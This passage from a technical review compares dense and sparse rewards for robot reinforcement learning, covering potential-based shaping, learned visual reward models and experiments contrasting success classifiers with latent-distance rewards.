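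The level of the first guess matters as well as its slope. Grześ cites a result that, for learners that explore by assuming the best about unfamiliar actions, shaping preserves this optimism if the potential is never below the best achievable return. In the corridor, minus the distance does not meet this condition, because it is negative everywhere except at the goal, while the best return from a sparse success reward is positive. Using 12 − d instead would meet it for a single success reward of 1. The first guess would still favour the dead end, but it would be higher than the return available there, and a learner whose estimates there keep falling has a reason to try the other direction.

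### Learning the potential from images

Writing a good potential by hand often requires positions that only a simulator records. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict dense rewards from two camera images and a written goal, and use its output as the potential. They freeze the image encoder, a pretrained vision model with 21 million parameters, and train only a small network on top of it.

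The training data come from 24 simulated manipulation tasks for which hand-written dense rewards already exist. The network sees pairs of moments from the same task and learns which has the higher reward. For a pair with scores s₀ and s₁, where the first moment is the better one, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s₀ − s₁)/2))

so only the order counts, not the size of the rewards. The data include random movements as well as expert ones. This gives the network examples of the clumsy states that a new agent visits, which videos of successes lack.

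The network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. Within a single attempt, it ordered moments much better when the attempt was an expert's than when it was random. This is a problem for training from scratch, because an untrained policy moves mostly at random. On drawer closing, a task held out of training, the network ordered only 51% of pairs correctly. However, the true reward in that task is mostly flat, and the predicted order still agreed fairly well with the true order on expert attempts.

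Krack and colleagues then trained policies on eight of the training tasks, for up to a million steps each. The base reward was the simulator's binary success signal, and the policies received object positions rather than images. A few tasks, such as closing a window, were solvable with the binary signal alone. Most required either the hand-written dense reward or the learned potential, and no policy solved an assembly task. The experiment shows that the network can replace a hand-written reward on tasks it was trained on, but it doesn't show that the network can supply a reward for tasks that lack one.

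They caution that the theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes a potential that depends on the state, and two different states can look the same to a camera. But the cancellation in the proof works for any sequence of numbers, including image scores. If the last potential is 0 and the first does not depend on the policy, shaping still changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount. A hidden object does make learning harder, because the same state may produce different shaping rewards at different times.

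### Goal-Contrastive Rewards on real robots

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) learn a potential from videos without recorded actions and keep correcting it while the robot trains. The potential is the similarity between the latent vectors of the current image and a goal image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training on the videos makes the potential rise during a successful attempt, roughly as γ raised to the number of steps remaining.

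A model trained only on videos of successes gave a high value to an image in which the arm was in its final pose but had not picked up the cube. Biza and colleagues therefore train the encoder to push the last frames of each failed episode away from the goal images, while pulling the goal images together. This is the latent-space counterpart of policy negatives, but it improves on them by using frames as negatives only when the episode has failed, so an improving policy does not fill the negatives with its own successes.

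The full reward is the sparse success reward plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The discount in front of Φ(s′) is missing, and this brings back a little of the level-based reward. With no step limit, the discounted sum of the plain differences is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

which amounts to paying the potential itself at every step with a weight of 1 − γ. In the corridor, with Φ = −d and γ at 0.97, the leftover term favours the dead end by 0.52. A single success reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.61 after discounting, so the goal wins, but not by much.

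In simulation, all four training runs learned to pick up a cube in two different set-ups and to move a can, and one of four learned to stack blocks. The competing rewards, which included versions of VICE and other classifier methods adapted to video, generally succeeded only at the easier cube task, as did versions without the contrastive correction.

Biza and colleagues also used the same learned potential to compare rewarding changes in the potential with rewarding its level. The two worked about equally well on the two cube tasks, but rewarding changes was clearly better on the can and stacking tasks. This is more direct evidence for rewarding changes than comparisons between whole systems provide.

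Real robots using the method learned each of three tasks in one to two hours: picking up a soft toy and opening a kettle with a table-mounted arm, and opening a drawer with an arm on a four-legged robot. They did not learn these tasks with the sparse reward alone. Pretrained models were used to detect success. For the toy and the drawer, a program checked the position and size of the object's outline in the image, and for the kettle, a vision-language model answered a yes-or-no question. The potential cannot correct errors in these detectors, because shaping preserves the best policy for the success signal even when that signal is wrong.

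Separate runs found four ways to open the drawer, including gripping it from above and hooking one finger through the handle. A learner that stored the demonstrated actions always copied the demonstrated grip.

### Learning from which attempts succeeded

A distance compares the current state with the goal. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare it with the agent's own history instead. They sort past attempts into successes and failures, and train a classifier to tell which group a state and action came from. Its logit, clipped to lie between −β and β, becomes the progress term:

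r(s, a) = [s is a success] + λ · clip(log w₊(s, a) − log w₋(s, a))

Here w₊ is the share of successful attempts that contain the state and action at that step, and w₋ is the same share for failed attempts. This β limits the progress term and is unrelated to GORDON's bonus.

An ordinary success classifier predicts whether the task is done now, so it labels both the start of the corridor and the dead end as unfinished. The new classifier distinguishes them. If 18 out of 20 successful attempts began with a step right, but only 50 out of 100 failed ones did, a step right scores log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and a step left scores log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. This is the first combined reward that scores the corridor's first step correctly, and it uses no map or distance. However, the classifier must be trained on some successes, and an agent that moves at random rarely succeeds.

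The progress term is not a difference of potentials, so by a result of Ng and colleagues, adding it changes which policies are optimal in some environments. But Tsao and colleagues prove that when the environment is deterministic and the shares come from exact counts, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the chance of success, whatever the values of λ and β.

They argue that making success impossible is always worse for the agent than keeping it possible. Once success is impossible, the agent is in a situation that no successful attempt has ever contained, so every remaining step receives the minimum reward, −λβ. While success is still possible, no step receives less than this minimum, and the agent can also earn the success reward of 1. The argument fails when outcomes are random, because an action that works once in a hundred tries can still appear in a successful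 attempt and receive a good score.

Most of the experiments start with policies trained by imitation and improve them. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the starting policies succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts. With the progress term, average success passed 80% in all three kitchens, and policies learned faster or reached a higher final success rate than with the sparse reward or the other shaping methods. On three tasks of moving objects into a cabinet, success reached about 90%, while the other methods brought no improvement. A general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters reached 90% success on four tasks in about half as many steps as with the sparse reward.

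In tests on a real robot arm, a person judged each attempt, and training took 1 to 1.5 hours per task. The arm learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, each with a success rate above 80% over 20 trials. With the sparse reward alone, it made no progress on the corn cob and drawer tasks.

The method did worse when its positives were limited to successes from the first 20 attempts instead of growing with new ones. Mixing successful attempts into the negatives also hurt, and learning slowed further as their share grew. This is consistent with the trouble that unlabelled successes cause among ordinary policy negatives. The classifier's logit was the most reliable reward, but other increasing functions of its output also beat the sparse reward. When training started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did no better than an older one whose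 classifier separates the agent's attempts from the demonstrations, regardless of success. Nearly all the agent's attempts fail early in such training, so the two classifiers learn from almost the same examples.

On the kitchen tasks, λ was 0.05 and the clip was 20, so a single step could add or subtract as much reward as a success gives. On the real arm, a step could add or subtract twice that much. With weights this large, a gated bonus could easily be unfaithful. The guarantee here holds for any weights, at least when outcomes are deterministic, and the real arm's results suggest that a little randomness doesn't do much harm.

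### Using a dense reward only at the start

If a potential is a first guess at the values, one can also supply that guess directly and then drop the dense reward. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this with a method called VLLR. The method improves a robot policy that has learned by imitation to do household tasks, such as finding a mug in another room and picking it up.

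A language model divides the task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress from camera images as a number from 0 to 1. The agent is rewarded only when progress exceeds its previous maximum, so it gets no reward for undoing and repeating a subgoal. But if the vision-language model, for example, wrongly detects a laptop and estimates progress at 0.9, the agent gets no more reward until its real progress passes 0.9. The program therefore compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours in time and discards isolated peaks.

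Asking a large model about every step would be too slow for a whole training run, so Yong and colleagues use the progress reward only for the first 200,000 steps, to train the network that estimates values. For the remaining 20 to 50 million steps, the reward is 10 for success plus 0.1 times the policy's "self-certainty", which measures how strongly it favours some actions over others.

| Task | Success reward only | With self-certainty | With value initialisation | With both |
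|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching an object | 65.2% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Finding an object | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Finding an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.1% |

Either addition alone gave most of the improvement. Value initialisation had a lasting effect even though it took up at most 1% of training and did not change the later reward.

Self-certainty carries more risk because it stays in the reward and has no direct connection with success. A policy that puts 90% of its probability on one of 20 actions, and spreads the rest evenly, has a self-certainty of about 2. At a weight of 0.1, it earns 0.2 per step, so 50 such steps earn as much as completing the task. The risk is smaller when training starts from a competent policy, because its confident actions are often good. Yong and colleagues found that self-certainty sped up training at this weight, but that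 too large a weight caused the policy to forget what it had learned and perform much worse.

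## Experiments that compare speed and faithfulness

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparisons between whole systems. For example, GORDON beat XIRL, but the two differed in more than their rewards. To compare the rewards themselves, an experiment has to change only the reward.

### What to hold fixed and what to measure

Both rewards should use the same goal images. They should also share an encoder, so that the classifier takes as input the same vectors that the distance compares. Otherwise, a better encoder can be mistaken for a better kind of reward. The learning algorithm, the starting policy and the number of steps the agent may take should also be the same.

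The budget is easy to miscount because failure labels, demonstrations, human answers and tuning all take effort. A researcher who tries three weights for one reward and keeps the best has given that reward three times as many steps. Using the same setting for both rewards can still favour one of them. In the U-shaped corridor, the plain distance reward favours the dead end in 50-step episodes and the goal in 51-step episodes, so a result at one episode length may not hold at another.

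Speed is the number of training steps a policy needs to reach a set success rate, say 80%. Success has to be measured independently of the reward, either by a person or from the simulator's record. Plotting the return and the success rate together during training also helps, because if the return keeps rising while success stalls, the agent is collecting reward for something other than the task.

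An average distance to the goal is a poor substitute for a success rate. An agent that always ends in the corridor's dead end finishes 2 cells from the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 70% of attempts and stops at the lower corner in the rest finishes 3.06 cells away on average, so it looks worse than the agent that never succeeds. The median can hide failures, since it would be 0 for the second agent even if 49% of its attempts failed.

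### Five success images per task

In an early experiment, Xie and colleagues directly compared a success classifier with a latent distance. Each new task came with five images of success and no failures. These were too few examples to train a classifier from scratch, so they used meta-learning, as MURAL later did.

They first collected many other tasks with labelled successes and failures. For each of these, the program takes one gradient step on a few successes, which changes the network's weights from θ to

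θ′ = θ − α∇L(successes; θ)

where L is the cross-entropy and α is the step size. It then measures the cross-entropy of the adapted network on other successes and failures from that task, and adjusts θ to lower it. After enough tasks, θ is a starting point from which a few successes are enough to produce a usable classifier. The reward is the classifier's output when it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

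In the first experiment, a simulated gripper had to push a rope, modelled as a string of pearls, into a given shape. The error is the average distance between matching pearls in the final and given shapes after the program lines up their centres. The table shows the results for 30 test tasks.

| Reward | Median error | Range of the middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
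| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| True rope distance | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The classifier clearly outperformed the distances, but it had information they lacked. Its training data covered 360 other rope shapes. For each one, the program had moved the rope around the table, changed its colour and labelled every version a success. This taught the classifier to ignore position and colour, which the error measure also ignores. The autoencoder was trained on the same images without the labels, so its distance could penalise the right shape in the wrong place. The experiment is good evidence that labels from related tasks help, but weaker evidence that a classifier is a better form of reward than a distance, because an encoder trained on those labels might have closed much of the gap.

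The policy also exploited the classifier's errors, since it received a high reward in most of the tasks that went badly. The threshold did not prevent this. Xie and colleagues suggested retraining the classifier on the states the policy reaches, as VICE does with policy negatives.

The second experiment took place in a first-person 3D game environment, where an agent had to walk to a particular object. The reward came from the camera image, but the policy received only the agent's position and orientation. After 50,000 steps of training on each of nine tasks, a person judged five attempts per task. An attempt counted as a success if the object appeared in the lower third of the view at any moment, so the agent didn't have to stop there. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of attempts with the classifier, 44% with the autoencoder distance and 33% with the pixel distance. The objects had also appeared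 in the classifier's training data, though in other combinations.

The third experiment used a real robot arm, which had to put two objects in a specified arrangement, such as a fork to the right of a plate. The robot planned its movements with a video prediction model and scored the predicted images with either the classifier or a distance. The classifier had been trained on 122 other arrangements, with the arm in a random position in every image so that its position would be uninformative. Over 20 tasks with unfamiliar objects, the classifier did substantially better than pixel distance and distance in an autoencoder's latent space.

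Xie and colleagues attributed an error to the classifier if it accepted a failed final image or rejected a correct plan, and to the planner if a plan looked successful in the predicted video but failed on the table. The planner caused about half of the failures on single arrangements. Xie and colleagues estimated that it could solve at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward. Unfamiliar objects nearby were a common cause of problems.

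### The same classifier, with and without a threshold

In *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021) trained one image classifier per task and turned its output p into either a dense reward, 2p − 1, or a sparse one, which is 0 when p is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. They tried both rewards with four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with each of two arms, and pushing an object.

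Average success was 56.9% with the dense reward and 49.8% with the sparse one. More than half of that gap comes from one algorithm on the pendulum task, where it succeeded in 99% of attempts with the dense reward and 38% with the sparse one. On the simpler reaching task, the three algorithms that learned anything useful averaged 47% success with either reward.

The accuracy of the classifier seems to have mattered more. The same three algorithms averaged 99% on that reaching task when the reward was the true distance. The classifier often failed when the arm hid the target from the camera, and changing the threshold can't recover information missing from the image. Ranking the four tasks by classifier test accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by policy success with the dense reward, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

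### Progress estimates and binary verdicts

More recent experiments often use a progress estimate as the dense reward, where a model estimates how much of the task is done. This differs from a latent distance, which measures how far the current image's vector is from a goal's vector.

Jiang and colleagues compared a binary reward with a dense reward based on estimated progress in WoVR, their system for training robot policies inside a learned video model, and kept everything else the same. The binary reward came from a small image classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. For the dense reward, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters took four consecutive frames as input and output a progress level from 0 to 10.

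The labels for that model depend on whether an attempt succeeds as well as on how soon. Every frame of a failed attempt is labeled 0, and frames before a success are labeled from 1 to 9 according to how soon the success comes. Four early frames aren't enough to determine how an attempt will end, so the best prediction is the average label over the attempts that succeed from there and those that fail. This makes the reward resemble the discounted future success described in earlier sections.

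Policies improved faster at first with the dense reward, but both rewards led to similar final success. Each attempt took about three times as long to generate with the dense reward, so using it saves time only if training needs less than about a third as many attempts. Jiang and colleagues used the binary reward in their main experiments.

Hand-written rewards can show the same pattern. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned faster when a reward for the direction and size of each turn was added to a constant penalty per step and a final bonus, but its final performance was equally good without the added reward. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) includes a test on two arm-reaching tasks in which an older learning method had performed worse than a new one. Training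 the older method with the negative distance to the target as its reward, instead of a sparse reward, reduced the gap by a factor of 3.6. Performance was still measured with the original sparse reward, so the distance reward affected only training. Straight-line distance is a good guide in reaching tasks, so these results provide little evidence about mazes.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between learned rewards. They trained a vision-language model to score a video of a whole attempt with a binary verdict, a continuous progress score or a progress level from 1 to 5. Each attempt received one score at the end, so none of these rewards is dense in the sense of changing with every action. They then used the rewards to improve policies that had already learned from demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with three training runs each.

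Policies trained with either kind of progress score improved nearly as fast as those trained with the simulator's true binary reward, but policies trained with the learned binary reward did much worse. Since the true binary reward worked well, the problem must be the learned verdicts rather than the binary form. One likely reason is that a progress score that is off by one level is still roughly right, while a wrong verdict gives a failed attempt full reward or a successful one no reward. WoVR's binary classifier did not have this problem, but it judged single frames from the learned video model, which may be an easier task.

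Lee and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts predicts how well it will train a policy. Across several versions of their model, the correlation was 0.83. This is convenient because measuring accuracy on stored videos takes far fewer resources than training a policy.

A progress model can have a small average error and still rank nearby states in the wrong order. *DenseReward* (2026) presents a model with an average error of 0.081, compared with about 0.29 for two general-purpose vision-language models. If progress in the corridor ran from 0 at the dead end to 1 at the goal, the cells on either side of the start would differ by only 0.09. Errors of 0.081 in opposite directions would reverse their order and send the agent left. A direct test of the slope is therefore useful, and *DenseReward* includes one. A simulated robot tries 28 possible actions, returning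 to the same state after each, and then carries out the one with the highest score.

### Object motion against a latent distance

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) describes a reward based on predicted motion rather than distance to the goal or estimated progress. A network learns from videos of people doing a task, such as opening a microwave, to predict how points on the relevant object will move from one frame to the next. The robot's reward depends on how well the actual movement matches the prediction. A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction counts 1, a point that moves 60 degrees off counts 0.5, and one that moves at right angles or backwards counts 0.

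At first the rewards were all positive, so the robot kept handling the object instead of finishing, which would have ended the episode. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from every reward to stop this. The agent in the corridor waits beside the goal for the same reason, and the same change fixes it.

One study compared its motion reward with VIP, a real latent distance. VIP's encoder learns from videos of people so that distance to the goal image reflects the time remaining. On a simulated cabinet, the two rewards and a hand-written dense reward worked about equally well. On a simulated microwave, the motion reward nearly matched the hand-written one, and learning with VIP was slower. The study also tested the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model on the microwave, using it to score each attempt from 1 to 5 at the end. RoboReward trained better policies than a true sparse reward but worse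 ones than any of the rewards given at every step, including VIP. This is only one task, but it suggests that feedback during an attempt can be more useful than a careful assessment at the end.

The curves from simulation show the best policy found so far at each point in training, so a policy that learns a skill and then loses it looks as good as one that keeps it. The tests on a real arm used the final policy. The arm started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations and practised for 100 episodes, which took 1 to 1.5 hours. In the table, the figures before practice come from 20 attempts per task with that starting policy, and the others are averages over three training runs.

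| Task | Before practice | Motion reward | VIP latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Folding a cloth | 45.0% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wiping a counter | 40.0% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practicing with VIP as the reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the arm stopped picking up the first corner and moved straight to the gripper's position in the goal image. The cloth still lay flat, much as in the cloth-draping test by Singh and colleagues that rewarded only the gripper's position. In a failed microwave attempt, the arm missed the handle and pulled anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, while the motion reward was zero because the door hadn't moved.

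This is the clearest real-robot result against a latent distance, but the comparison was uneven. Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task and specified the relevant object for it, while VIP is one general encoder that receives a goal image. A latent distance that ignored the arm, as GORDON's does, might have avoided the cloth failure.

### Visual shaping with a sparse reward

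Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, add a learned visual term to a task's own reward. A video model scores how well clips of the agent match a written description, such as "a robot gripper pulling a stick". A second network learns from these scores to give each state s a relevance f(s). The reward is

r(s) = r_task(s) + w · E[log σ(f(s) − f(s′))]

where σ is the sigmoid function, w is a weight and E is an average over states s′ from the ten best-matching clips so far. The visual term is thus a log-probability, for the event that the current state fits the description better than a state from those clips. It measures neither distance nor progress.

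The experiments cover ten simulated manipulation tasks, with five training runs per task. The last column of the table gives the results when a binary success signal replaces the hand-written dense reward.

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | Dense reward and visual term | Sparse reward and visual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Unplugging a peg | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Pushing around a wall | 10% | 60% | 30% |
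| Pushing backward | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Pushing forward | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Pulling with a stick | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Placing on a shelf | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Three easy tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 54% | 51% |

The first two columns show the effect of the visual term, which helped on four tasks and hurt slightly on one. The last column shows the effect of removing the hand-written reward. Success then averaged 51%, but the effect varied by task. Success fell on five tasks, to zero on four of them, but rose from 20% to 90% on hammering, where the hand-written reward had probably been limiting the agent. The last column can't show what the visual term adds to a sparse reward, because nobody ran the sparse reward alone. Results also varied a lot between runs, so only the large differences mean much.

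The visual term could not replace the task reward on a simulated humanoid robot. On four tasks, including running and sitting down, the agent scored below 10 out of 1,000 with the visual term alone, and between 735 and 919 with both the visual term and the task reward. Yet over 100 attempts at the sitting task, f had a correlation of 0.96 with success. A signal can therefore separate finished successes from failures almost perfectly and still be useless for training from scratch. The 0.83 correlation in the RoboReward experiments is consistent with this, because those policies started from demonstrations and mostly produced attempts similar to those the reward model had seen.

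### The comparisons side by side

The table sets these results beside the main comparisons from earlier sections. A dash means that the experiment doesn't settle which reward was faster.

| Study | Task and inputs to the reward | Rewards compared | Learned faster | Succeeded more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Shaping a rope, images | Classifier, autoencoder distance, pixel distance | – | Classifier (median error 0.27, against 0.59 and 0.54) |
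| Xie and colleagues | Walking to an object, images | The same three | – | Classifier (77.8%, against 44% and 33%) |
| Mohtasib and colleagues | Four control tasks, images | Classifier output with and without a threshold | – | Without (56.9%, against 49.8%) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Household manipulation, images | Progress estimate, binary classifier | Progress, counted in attempts | About equal |
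| Lee and colleagues | Three manipulation tasks, videos | Learned progress, learned verdict | Progress | Progress |
| Verghese and Atkeson | Three tasks on a real arm, videos | Object motion, VIP latent distance | Object motion | Object motion (69%, against 18%) |
| Luo and colleagues | Ten manipulation tasks, videos and states | Dense reward with and without a visual term | – | With (54%, against 44%) |
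| VICE | Simulated pushing | VICE, fixed classifier, true binary signal | – | VICE (final distance 0.09, against 0.25 and 0.17) |
| VICE-RAQ | Three tasks on a real arm, images | VICE-RAQ, fixed classifier | – | VICE-RAQ (100%, against 0%) |
| Sibling Rivalry | Point maze, positions | Distance with and without anti-goals | With | With (five runs of five, against none) |
| MURAL | Seven simulated tasks, states | MURAL, VICE | MURAL | MURAL on most tasks |
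| Protopapa and colleagues | Packing shoes, object boxes | Latent distance with and without a learned bonus | – | With (81.5%, against 0%) |

No experiment in the table compares a learned classifier with a latent distance on the same encoder and the same examples. GORDON comes closest, because its classifier takes as input the same vectors that its distance compares. But its test of a bonus without a distance used the simulator's true signal instead of the classifier.

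Changing only the policy's inputs can reverse a result. When Luo and colleagues tested pushing an object around a wall, adding the visual term raised success from 10% to 60% if the policy received a numerical description of the state, but lowered it from 33% to 17% if the policy received camera images.

The route to the goal matters at least as much. Only the maze experiments, in Sibling Rivalry and parts of MURAL, involve a long detour. Because the rope, microwave and pushing tasks have no such detour, a distance reward that fails in them probably fails because the encoder tracks the wrong thing.

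Demonstrations make sparse rewards more effective because the policy starts out with some successes. A policy that already succeeds in 40% of attempts has about a 98% chance of at least one success in a batch of eight. The randomly moving agent in the corridor, which succeeded once in 65 episodes, has only about a 12% chance. The near tie in WoVR therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that starts without demonstrations.

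The number of goal examples differs just as widely. VIP works from a goal image, while VICE-RAQ used 80 examples and MURAL used 150. Xie and colleagues used five images per task, in addition to thousands of labelled images from other tasks. A classifier can learn from more examples which details to ignore, but averaging more goal images into one vector doesn't train the encoder. None of the comparisons in the table varies the number of examples, so they can't show how many a classifier needs to outperform a latent-distance reward.
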